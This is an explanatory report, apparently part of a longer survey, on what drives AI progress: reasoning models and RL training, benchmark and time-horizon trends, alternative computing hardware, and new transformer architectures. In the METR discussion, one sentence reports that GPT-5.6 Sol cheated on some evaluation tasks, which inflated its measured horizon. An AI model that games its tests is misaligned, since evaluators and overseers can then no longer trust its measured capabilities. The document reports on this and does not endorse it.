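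Developers started with mathematics because the answers are easy to grade. For programming, they use software tests to grade the answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public collection built from about 450,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Its pipeline keeps a change as a task only if at least one test fails before the known fix and every failing test passes after it. After all filtering, 21,336 tasks remained. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Developers also pay about $20,000 apiece for copies of websites where models can practise tasks such as ordering a meal.

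### Thinking time as a new axis

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, which limits how much sequential computation it can do before it produces the next token. A model can get past that limit by writing out its working before it answers, because it reads back every token it writes. A 60-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to 600,000 layers in sequence before it answers. The written working also stores intermediate results. In effect, it brings back the step-by-step recurrence that the 2017 transformer design removed, but with text instead of a hidden state.

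OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It compared o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with its ordinary model GPT-4o on the AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematics students in the United States:

| Share of problems solved | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

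The announcement's main text puts GPT-4o at 12 percent. Running GPT-4o 64 times raised its score by only four points, so extra compute did little for a model without the new training. o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more compute for either reinforcement learning or thinking. OpenAI plotted both kinds of compute on logarithmic axes, which means steady gains took exponentially more compute.

A version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. With 10,000 allowed per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

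Models have since solved problems much harder than those in school competitions. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Too little is public about Astra's design to say how much of that rise came from training.

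### Ten times the pretraining compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same gain as reasoning. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier GPT models, then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from.

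The same method gave a central estimate of a tenfold gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of 1 to 100. Claude 3.7 can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could roughly separate the effect of training from that of thinking time. The two contributed about equally, or about 3.2-fold each for a tenfold gain. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20, and the tenfold figure does not account for this increase.

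Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain because they had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored other improvements in pretraining, which could make their figure too low. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning.

They think the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is consistent with the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, but not with the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues got by extending their fitted lines to 2023 budgets. Reasoning was a large step by any of these measures, but it may have been a smaller one than the transformer.

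### Better models on the same base

Models built on the same base model share its architecture, so the differences between them must come from later training. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that reinforcement learning and other later training drove 18 months of gains. It is not certain that all these models share a base, because Ho and Berg think o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead.

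The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, roughly measures how much these models improved. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o, released in May 2024, a score of 128.8 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0. At the rate earlier models without reasoning improved, a rise of that size would have taken more than three years.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains why OpenAI chose this route. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, which would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Reasoning training offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost. But Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also gained significantly from larger pretraining runs in the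 same period.

Open models allow a more direct comparison. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3, each with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. The version trained for long reasoning scored 144.8 on Epoch's index and the ordinary one scored 139.0, and their 90 percent intervals do not overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and a revised version scored 155.2 that August. If the revision kept V4's architecture, as its name suggests, DeepSeek gained those six points without a new design.

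Models with quite different designs can also score about the same. Kimi K3, which has many recurrent layers, scored 157.3 in July 2026, and its interval overlaps with that of the revised V4-Pro, which uses compressed attention. Their data and training also differ, so this is only weak evidence that the choice between the two designs matters little.

### When did the trend steepen?

Epoch's index suggests that the pace of progress changed, but estimates of when differ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

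| Analysis | Pace before | Pace after | Start of the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, by type of model | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| Epoch's index, earlier analysis | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | – | 40 percent faster | October 2024 |

The first row compares non-reasoning models with reasoning models. On Epoch's fitted lines, the reasoning models also started about 4.7 points higher, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. The earlier Epoch AI analysis in the second row dates the acceleration to five months before o1 appeared. If that date is right, reasoning models can't explain all of the acceleration.

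The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also partly a comparison between two periods, because Epoch treats every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer thinking and written reasoning all arrived within a few months. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, mostly in mathematics and programming. It did not speed up on the fourth, which uses coding tasks that allow only five submissions and no outside tools.

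METR's own report, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), also found that the time horizon had grown faster in recent years. It had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the last figure was 109 days. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent.

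The horizons of individual models are less certain, because few of the tasks are long enough to test the newest models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's at about 11 hours if its cheating on some tasks counts as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

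Progress also looks weaker where answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its November 2026 update, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

All these trends plot performance against time, so they can steepen because developers spend more. The compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold from o1 to o3, and Epoch AI warned in *How far can reasoning models scale* that such growth would soon have to slow to that of total training compute, roughly fourfold a year. Epoch's index was still rising at its faster rate in June 2026. To find out whether each unit of compute now produces a larger performance gain, researchers would need figures for reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI says too few are public to estimate a trend.

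AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Such research could improve architectures as well as training. Outsiders can't tell from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) which of the two it has improved, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

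### Without written working

Ward, Gould and Woodruff isolated the effect of written reasoning by forbidding it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning), they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. The time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, doubled about every 373 days (95 percent interval 167 to 691), compared with 182 days in an earlier METR study of software tasks that allowed written reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.5 reached only about three minutes. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

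GPT-6 Astra complicates that conclusion. Its time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The figure is rough, because Astra solved nearly everything in ten of the benchmarks, and the estimate assumes that it would have failed ten hypothetical, longer ones. But raw scores rose sharply too. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 55 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while GPT-5.5 scored 1 percent. Something other than longer written reasoning improved between the two models, possibly the architecture, the pretraining or the later training.

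### Architecture as a condition

The gains from reasoning models may depend more on architecture than comparisons using a single base model suggest. A long chain of reasoning helps only if the model can use what it wrote thousands of tokens earlier. The LSTMs described above made little use of text more than a few hundred tokens back, so they would probably have gained much less from long reasoning.

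Memory matters too, especially in training, when a model generates many long attempts at once. A smaller cache, like DeepSeek-V4's, lets one machine hold far more of these attempts, and mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. These savings make longer reasoning more practical, though o1 came out well before V4 and so did not depend on its smaller cache.

Reinforcement learning also needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance that any of the 64 will be right is only about 0.6 percent, and under the method above the model learns nothing from a group with no right answer. A better architecture, better pretraining data or a larger training run can raise that success rate.

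Published comparisons mostly change one ingredient at a time. The two Qwen3 models have the same size and basic design but different training, and they score nearly six points apart on Epoch's index. Kimi Linear changed the attention layers, kept the training recipe the same, and cut pretraining compute by a factor of about 1.16. Neither result shows how much smaller the gains from reinforcement learning would have been with an older architecture. To measure that, researchers would have to give old and new designs the same pretraining data and reinforcement learning, then compare them at equal total compute, including the compute used to generate reasoning.

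## Could new physics in hardware drive the next curve?

On present evidence, hardware that computes with light, analogue currents or quantum effects is unlikely to drive the next large rise in AI performance. Conventional chips still deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, and spending on training grows much faster. Engineers have run small language models partly on optical hardware, but one of the most advanced optical processors does less work per watt than a graphics processor from 2022. A new device would also have to reduce the time and energy needed to move data, which faster arithmetic alone doesn't do.

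### Chips, spending and software

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, both updated in November 2026, give these growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
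| Compute used to train a frontier model, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so spending and better chips together account for roughly all the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters comes from spending and one quarter from chips. The split is approximate because the rates cover different periods. Software efficiency probably grows faster than chip performance per dollar, since the estimates discussed earlier range from about 1.6-fold (Patel and Han) to 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues) a year.

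The 49 percent figure has a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI based it on 24 kinds of chip sold between 2023 and 2025, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. It also doesn't account for delays caused by memory, networks and software.

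If conventional chips keep becoming 49 percent more cost-effective each year, a new device that takes ten years to reach the market will compete with chips 54 times as cost-effective as today's. At the slower rate that Epoch AI gives for the period since the early 2010s, a doubling every 2.5 years, those chips would still be 16 times as cost-effective.

### What ordinary chips can still gain

Using fewer bits per number has been one of the easiest ways to speed up AI chips. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with the drop to 4 giving about an eightfold gain. From 4 bits, only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4.

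Memory and packaging (the assembly of processor and memory into one unit) now matter as much as transistors. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. In 2025, it and advanced packaging limited AI chip production, rather than processor dies, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Faster or cheaper memory would directly help models with long contexts or large mixtures of experts, without requiring a new kind of computing.

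Specialisation is another source of gains. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for neural networks, offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times. Part of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Engineers could specialise further by building the transformer's exact sequence of operations into the circuits, but the chip would lose much of its value if developers changed the architecture.

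*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) predicted that as transistors approached their minimum size, progress would shift from the "Bottom" of computing, meaning semiconductor physics and manufacturing, to the "Top", meaning software, algorithms and hardware design. The paper expected gains from the Top to be large but irregular, with diminishing returns. Rewriting a program speeds up only that program, whereas shrinking transistors made almost every program faster.

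Their best-known example is a four-line matrix calculation. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, translating it from Python to C made it 47 times faster. Spreading the work over parallel processors and using special features of the Intel chip brought the total speedup to 62,806 times. Much of the waste in ordinary software comes from building programs on top of general-purpose ones. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of twenty such layers, each 80 percent as efficient as custom code, which together make a program about 87 times slower than it needs to be.

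AI developers have already achieved much of this gain. Their matrix multiplications run in carefully tuned code on specialised chips, and the newest improvement to FlashAttention described earlier was only 7.3 percent. Otherwise, the prediction has held up fairly well. Performance per dollar has kept rising through new chip designs and number formats that use fewer bits, although Epoch AI still lists denser transistors among the causes.

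### Amdahl's law

Most proposals for new physics speed up one operation, usually matrix multiplication. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job. If an operation takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that 60 percent of the time goes on matrix multiplication and a new device does it 100 times faster. The remaining 40 percent takes as long as before, and the 60 percent shrinks to 0.6 percent. The job now takes 40.6 percent of the original time, so it runs about 2.5 times faster. Making the multiplications instantaneous would add almost nothing.

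| Share of time affected | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A 2.5-fold gain at no additional cost would equal a little over two years of improvement in conventional chips at the current rate. On a scaling curve with an exponent of 0.08, it would lower the reducible loss by about 7 percent.

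The share p depends heavily on what the model is doing. When the 70-billion-parameter model from the discussion of attention writes a single text, the hardware reads 140 GB of weights for each token, which takes 17.5 milliseconds at 8 terabytes a second. The 140 billion operations take only about 0.14 milliseconds at the H100's 990 trillion operations a second, so faster arithmetic would save less than 1 percent of the time. If the hardware writes about 125 texts together, it can use each weight for all of them after reading it once, and the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. New arithmetic devices are therefore most useful for training, reading long inputs and serving many users at once.

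The same law applies to energy. *A New Kind of Computer*, by the optical-processor company Lightmatter, concedes that moving data takes at least as much energy and time as computing. If the two use equal energy, eliminating the energy used for computing would only halve the total.

Saving energy also saves little money compared with the price of a chip. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $2,800 at an assumed 8 cents each. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at release. A device that used a tenth of the energy but cost 10 percent more would save nothing overall by this estimate, which ignores cooling and buildings. Its main benefit would be to let a developer run more computing on a limited power connection. That could be valuable, because the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI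 energy use*.

### Multiplying with light

Optical (photonic) processors are the furthest developed of the alternatives that use new physics for arithmetic. When light of brightness x passes through an element that transmits a fraction w of it, it comes out with brightness wx. A detector that receives many such beams adds up their brightnesses. A grid of these elements can therefore multiply a matrix by a vector in the time light takes to cross the chip.

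A chip that represents numbers as the brightness of light needs a way to handle a neural network's negative weights and inputs, because brightness can't be negative. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with two colours of light. Each input is written as the difference of two positive numbers, one per colour. An adjustable element sends a fraction of the first colour to output A and the rest to output B. It sends the same fraction of the second colour to B and the rest to A. The signal is the brightness at A minus the brightness at B.

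Suppose the input is −0.4, written as 0.3 − 0.7, and the weight is 0.6, written as 0.8 − 0.2. Output A receives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Output B receives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. A minus B is −0.24, the correct product. Older designs without such a method may need up to four multiplications to compute one signed product.

The main obstacle for optical hardware is converting digital numbers to light and back. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) models a converter's power as proportional to 2^b, where b is the number of bits, so going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies the power by 16. The trend in AI towards numbers with fewer bits therefore helps optical hardware more than it helps conventional chips.

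Larger optical grids do more multiplications for each conversion. A 16 × 16 grid does 256 multiplications for 16 inputs and 16 outputs, or eight per conversion. A 1,024 × 1,024 grid would do 512 per conversion. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis which found that optical transformers save energy mainly when models are large and process many inputs at once. But a larger grid divides each beam among more outputs and loses more light on the way, so it needs stronger lasers.

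Attention causes a further difficulty because its queries and keys both depend on the text. In a feed-forward layer, the weights stay fixed while the inputs change, so the weights can be set slowly. One common optical design, a mesh of interferometers (devices that split light and recombine it), needs its settings recalculated for each new matrix. For a 12 × 12 matrix, this can take 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, in which time an H100 could do more than a trillion operations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such meshes are unsuitable for attention.

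### Optical processors on real models

Lightmatter's 2025 processor is among the largest systems with published measurements. It has four 128 × 128 optical grids, about a million optical components and 50 billion transistors. Most of the transistors are needed because the light-based part cannot work alone. The processor ran ResNet (an image network), BERT (an early transformer for analysing text) and a system that plays Atari games. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightmatter's competitor Lightelligence, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026) that, without retraining, it kept 97.8 percent of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a standard set of small images.

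The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second and uses 78 watts of electrical power plus 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. The H100, released in 2022, can reach 1.4 trillion per watt on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). It is also about 15 times as fast overall. The comparison is inexact because the chips use different number formats, but it shows no sign of an optical advantage.

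Experiments with newer optical devices have used much smaller hardware. Ren and colleagues ran the matrix operations of a four-layer text model, BERT-mini, on a 16 × 16 grid, while conventional electronics did the softmax, normalisation and residual connections. The system sorted news articles into four categories with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.0 percent for an all-electronic version. The scores for individual categories are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests a test of only about 50 articles per category. In that case, the difference is about five articles out of 200.

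The grid could in principle perform 51 trillion operations a second, since its input devices can change 50 billion times a second. A large model would still be awkward to run. Kimi K3 uses vectors of 7,168 numbers, and the grid would have to process a square matrix of that width in about 200,000 blocks. Each block needs new weights, and the weight settings change much more slowly than the inputs.

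Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, used a photonic chip to compute the products in attention, of queries and keys and of attention weights and values, for a language model with 25.8 million parameters. The chip could do this because both factors in its multiplications can change at every step. It computed with about 5 bits of precision. The model's text stayed on topic but contained grammatical and factual errors, as one would expect from any model so small.

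The chip's weak point was its speed. It sets its values with tiny heaters, and each cell multiplies four pairs of numbers every 80 microseconds. Counting additions, each cell does 100,000 operations a second, about a ten-billionth of an H100's speed. Ning and colleagues calculate that a scaled-up version with fast modulators could reach 4.6 trillion operations a second per watt on attention and 9.5 trillion with fixed weights. In both cases, most of the power would go to converters rather than the optical parts. If the projection also assumes 5-bit numbers, the attention figure is about equal to the H100's when operations are weighted by their number of bits, as Epoch AI does.

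Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, an optical design made for matrices that change was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, even after they counted the energy used by converters, lasers and memory. However, the winning entry was one of the research group's own designs, and the comparison was between a simulated device and real products. The result is a reason to build the device, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements on Lightmatter's hardware.

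Lumai, a company that grew out of research at the University of Oxford, has announced the largest language models reported to run on optical hardware. It says that its server runs versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with light doing the core mathematics and digital chips handling control and software. It recommends the system for work limited by arithmetic, such as processing long inputs, which fits the earlier calculation. At the small end of the range, *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted optical processor with nine inputs and three outputs.

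Nearly all of these systems run already-trained networks, whereas a scaling curve describes training. Ren and colleagues also trained a network on their chip, including the backward pass. It learned to separate 200 points into two classes with 94 percent accuracy. This is a useful proof of principle, but the task is far simpler than training a language model.

Light may help AI sooner by carrying data than by doing arithmetic. Lightmatter says its current priority is connecting millions of chips. The survey lists its Passage interconnect as an early product with a total capacity of 114 terabits a second, or about 14 terabytes. Such links could reduce delays when a model's experts on different chips exchange results.

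### Computing inside the memory

Analogue in-memory computing addresses the movement of weights, a problem that optical arithmetic mostly doesn't solve. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from cells that share a wire add together. An array of cells can therefore multiply a matrix by a vector without reading out the weights.

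Analog in-memory computing needs the same kind of converters as optical hardware, and the conductances that store the weights are noisy and can drift over time. An array of 1,024 × 1,024 cells also holds only about a million weights, so storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 2.7 million arrays, even with only one cell per weight. Because K3 uses 3.7 percent of its parameters for each token, most of the arrays would be idle most of the time.

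Attention is again harder to run in analogue memory than the feed-forward layers, because the hardware has to write new keys and values for every token. Some types of cell are slow to write or wear out after many writes. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about phase-change materials, which store a value in the arrangement of their atoms, especially when they are used for training. Analogue memory therefore suits a small model that runs unchanged for a long time, such as a speech recogniser in a phone, better than a frontier training run.

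Neuromorphic chips borrow other ideas from the brain. In a spiking design, a unit sends a pulse only when its input passes a threshold, and units that receive no pulses do almost no work. If a tenth of the units are active at a given moment, the chip needs about a tenth of the additions. Graphics processors gain little from such scattered activity because they work fastest on full blocks of numbers. It is hard to train a spiking network to match an ordinary one. The largest model in the spiking scaling study mentioned earlier had about a thousandth of K3's parameters.

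The strongest result for this group in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* is from IBM's NorthPole, which is up to five times as energy-efficient as the H100 on image tasks. NorthPole places memory next to its arithmetic units, but it computes digitally with ordinary transistors. Its advantage comes from arranging existing technology better, the kind of improvement that Leiserson and colleagues recommended.

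### Superconductors, reversible circuits, thermal noise and qubits

The remaining candidates are further from use in AI, so their physical limits are a better guide to their prospects than benchmark scores.

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy, but most of them need temperatures of about 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator needs (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, and real ones need several times more. The chip therefore has to use well under a hundredth of the energy of a conventional one to save energy overall. Dense superconducting memory is also hard to build, so a large model's weights would have to come from separate memory kept at a higher temperature.

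Reversible computing aims to reduce a different energy loss, the heat released when a circuit erases information. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules, a result known as Landauer's limit. A circuit whose steps can all run backwards erases nothing, so the limit doesn't apply to it. However, present chips use far more energy than the limit requires. An H100 at its best uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, which would be 250,000 times the minimum even if each operation erased 1,000 bits.

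Reversible circuits can also recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits waste in charging and discharging wires. To do so, they must switch slowly. In the ideal case, a circuit that switches ten times more slowly loses a tenth of the energy per step, but matching the original throughput then takes ten times as many circuits. Chips now cost far more than the electricity they use, so the extra chips would cost more than the electricity saved.

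Thermodynamic computers use the random motion of electrons to draw random samples. The designer builds a circuit whose natural fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution, so each reading is a sample. A digital chip has to calculate such samples step by step. But a language model samples only once per token, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries, after billions of operations to compute the probabilities. By Amdahl's law, even instant sampling would not noticeably speed up today's models. The approach needs an architecture in which most of the computation is sampling.

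Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. For some problems, such as factoring large numbers, the known quantum algorithms are exponentially faster than the known ordinary ones. Nobody has found a comparable speed-up for training transformers. Lightmatter also points to the difficulty of finding provably better algorithms, along with the more familiar problems of errors and scale.

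More modest speed-ups can vanish in practice. Suppose an ordinary search takes n steps and a quantum one takes √n. Suppose also, using speeds invented for illustration, that a graphics processor does 10^15 steps a second and an error-corrected quantum computer does a million. The two machines take equally long when n is 10^18, at about 17 minutes each, and the graphics processor is faster for any shorter search. Training also requires reading the data, and reading trillions of tokens takes trillions of steps on any computer.

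### New devices and new architectures

These comparisons mostly measure how well a new device runs the transformer. Designers shaped the transformer to suit graphics processors, so the test puts other devices at a disadvantage. If a different device became common, the hardware lottery could favour another architecture.

Optical processors might suit recurrent networks such as the LSTM if they could run the sequential steps fast enough. Lightelligence's PACE processor multiplies a vector by a 64 × 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds, so 1,000 such steps in sequence would take 3 microseconds, not counting the time for the gates. Lightelligence has used PACE to run a recurrent algorithm that searches for low-energy arrangements of magnets, and Liu and colleagues report that it was about 100 times as fast as commercial graphics processors on that task. A 64 × 64 grid is much too small for a modern language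 model, and nobody knows whether a larger one could keep the same speed and precision.

A simple lens can also use light to perform a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. A network can use this transform to mix information from all the tokens in a text without comparing every pair. In November 2026 the German company Q.ANT announced an optical processor that performs Fourier transforms inside a large language model, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. A layer of this kind would have to match attention's ability to pick out one relevant token, which the transform can't do by itself because it mixes tokens the same way whatever the text says.

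Hardware also influences architecture through the amount of compute it provides. Gundlach and colleagues infer that gains which grow with scale favour the developers with the most compute. If a new architecture improved on the transformer's scaling slope by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, a device that offered ten times the compute for the same money would roughly double the new architecture's advantage.

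Developers now get that tenfold increase by spending more. At fivefold growth a year, it takes about 1.4 years. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, at 49 percent a year, it would take nearly six. New physics would then be worth much more than it is today, if it lowered the cost of complete systems, including memory.

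## Which new designs are proposed, and what have they shown?

Most proposals for replacing or extending the transformer address one of two weaknesses. A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential work on each token, and its weights stop changing when training ends. The best-tested proposal is to run some layers twice. In one large study, this reduced training compute by 7 to 18 percent and gave a slightly steeper scaling curve. More radical designs have solved puzzles with tiny networks or learned well from little text, but most of their published tests are too small, or compare models that are too loosely matched, to show a better scaling curve.

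### A fixed number of steps per token

A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates that each test whether enough of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, as long as the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer therefore can't solve problems that need ever deeper threshold circuits as the input grows.

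Suppose a text describes five cups being shuffled repeatedly and asks for their final order. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly for every number of shuffles. An LSTM can, because it updates its state at every token, but this also made it slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

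The theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, which may be very long. A transformer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results the same way, so 1,024 shuffles take only ten rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that 32 layers are enough for problems of this kind with 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000, which is about four more layers for each doubling of the length. In their experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn such tasks also grew with the logarithm of the length.

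Written working relaxes the limit further, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle and then deal with one shuffle at a time. The benefit depends on how much it writes, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved for inputs of n tokens:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth threshold circuits |
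| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most |
| Proportional to n | Also every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey from August, describes the same divide between models with and without written working. The theorem is therefore an argument against transformers that answer immediately, not against reasoning models. The remaining objection to reasoning models is the amount of computation they use, since they run the whole model to produce each token of working. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), repeating layers and adding blank tokens also makes a transformer more powerful, though less so than written working does, and keeps the work parallel.

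### Learning stops when training ends

A released model's weights normally stay fixed during use. The model can use new information in its context, but loses it when the context ends. *The Post-Transformer Era*, a newsletter article, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI see models' inability to learn on the job as a major bottleneck. Adding a new field of knowledge to a trained model usually means training it again on a mix of the new data and much of the old, according to *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Training on the new data alone can make the model forget what it learned before.

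No theorem establishes how much models lose by not learning during use, and the usual scaling curves can't measure it, because they plot a finished model's loss on text like its training data. A design that kept learning during use would have a new way to improve, and could be very valuable even if its loss after pretraining were no lower than a transformer's.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its hidden numbers through the same layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic step as

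h_{r+1} = F(h_r)

Here h_r is the list of numbers for each token after r passes, and F is the repeated block of layers, which uses the same weights in each pass. Many designs also have ordinary layers before and after the loop. Some let the number of passes vary, so the model can use more computation on a hard token without writing extra text. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate results are numbers inside the network, not words.

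Looping saves parameters but not computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that N passes multiply training compute by about N, so a looped model has to beat a transformer trained with the same compute, not just one with the same number of parameters. One comparison that Le and colleagues review tested a 12-layer block run twice against an ordinary 24-layer transformer, with the same number of layer steps and the same 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, at 34.3 against 29.3, but predicted ordinary text less well, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, probably because it had half as many layers to store knowledge in.

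Schwethelm and colleagues measured that loss with a scaling law. They found that r passes through one block are worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so two passes are worth about 1.4 blocks and four about 1.9, though each pass takes as much compute as a separate block.

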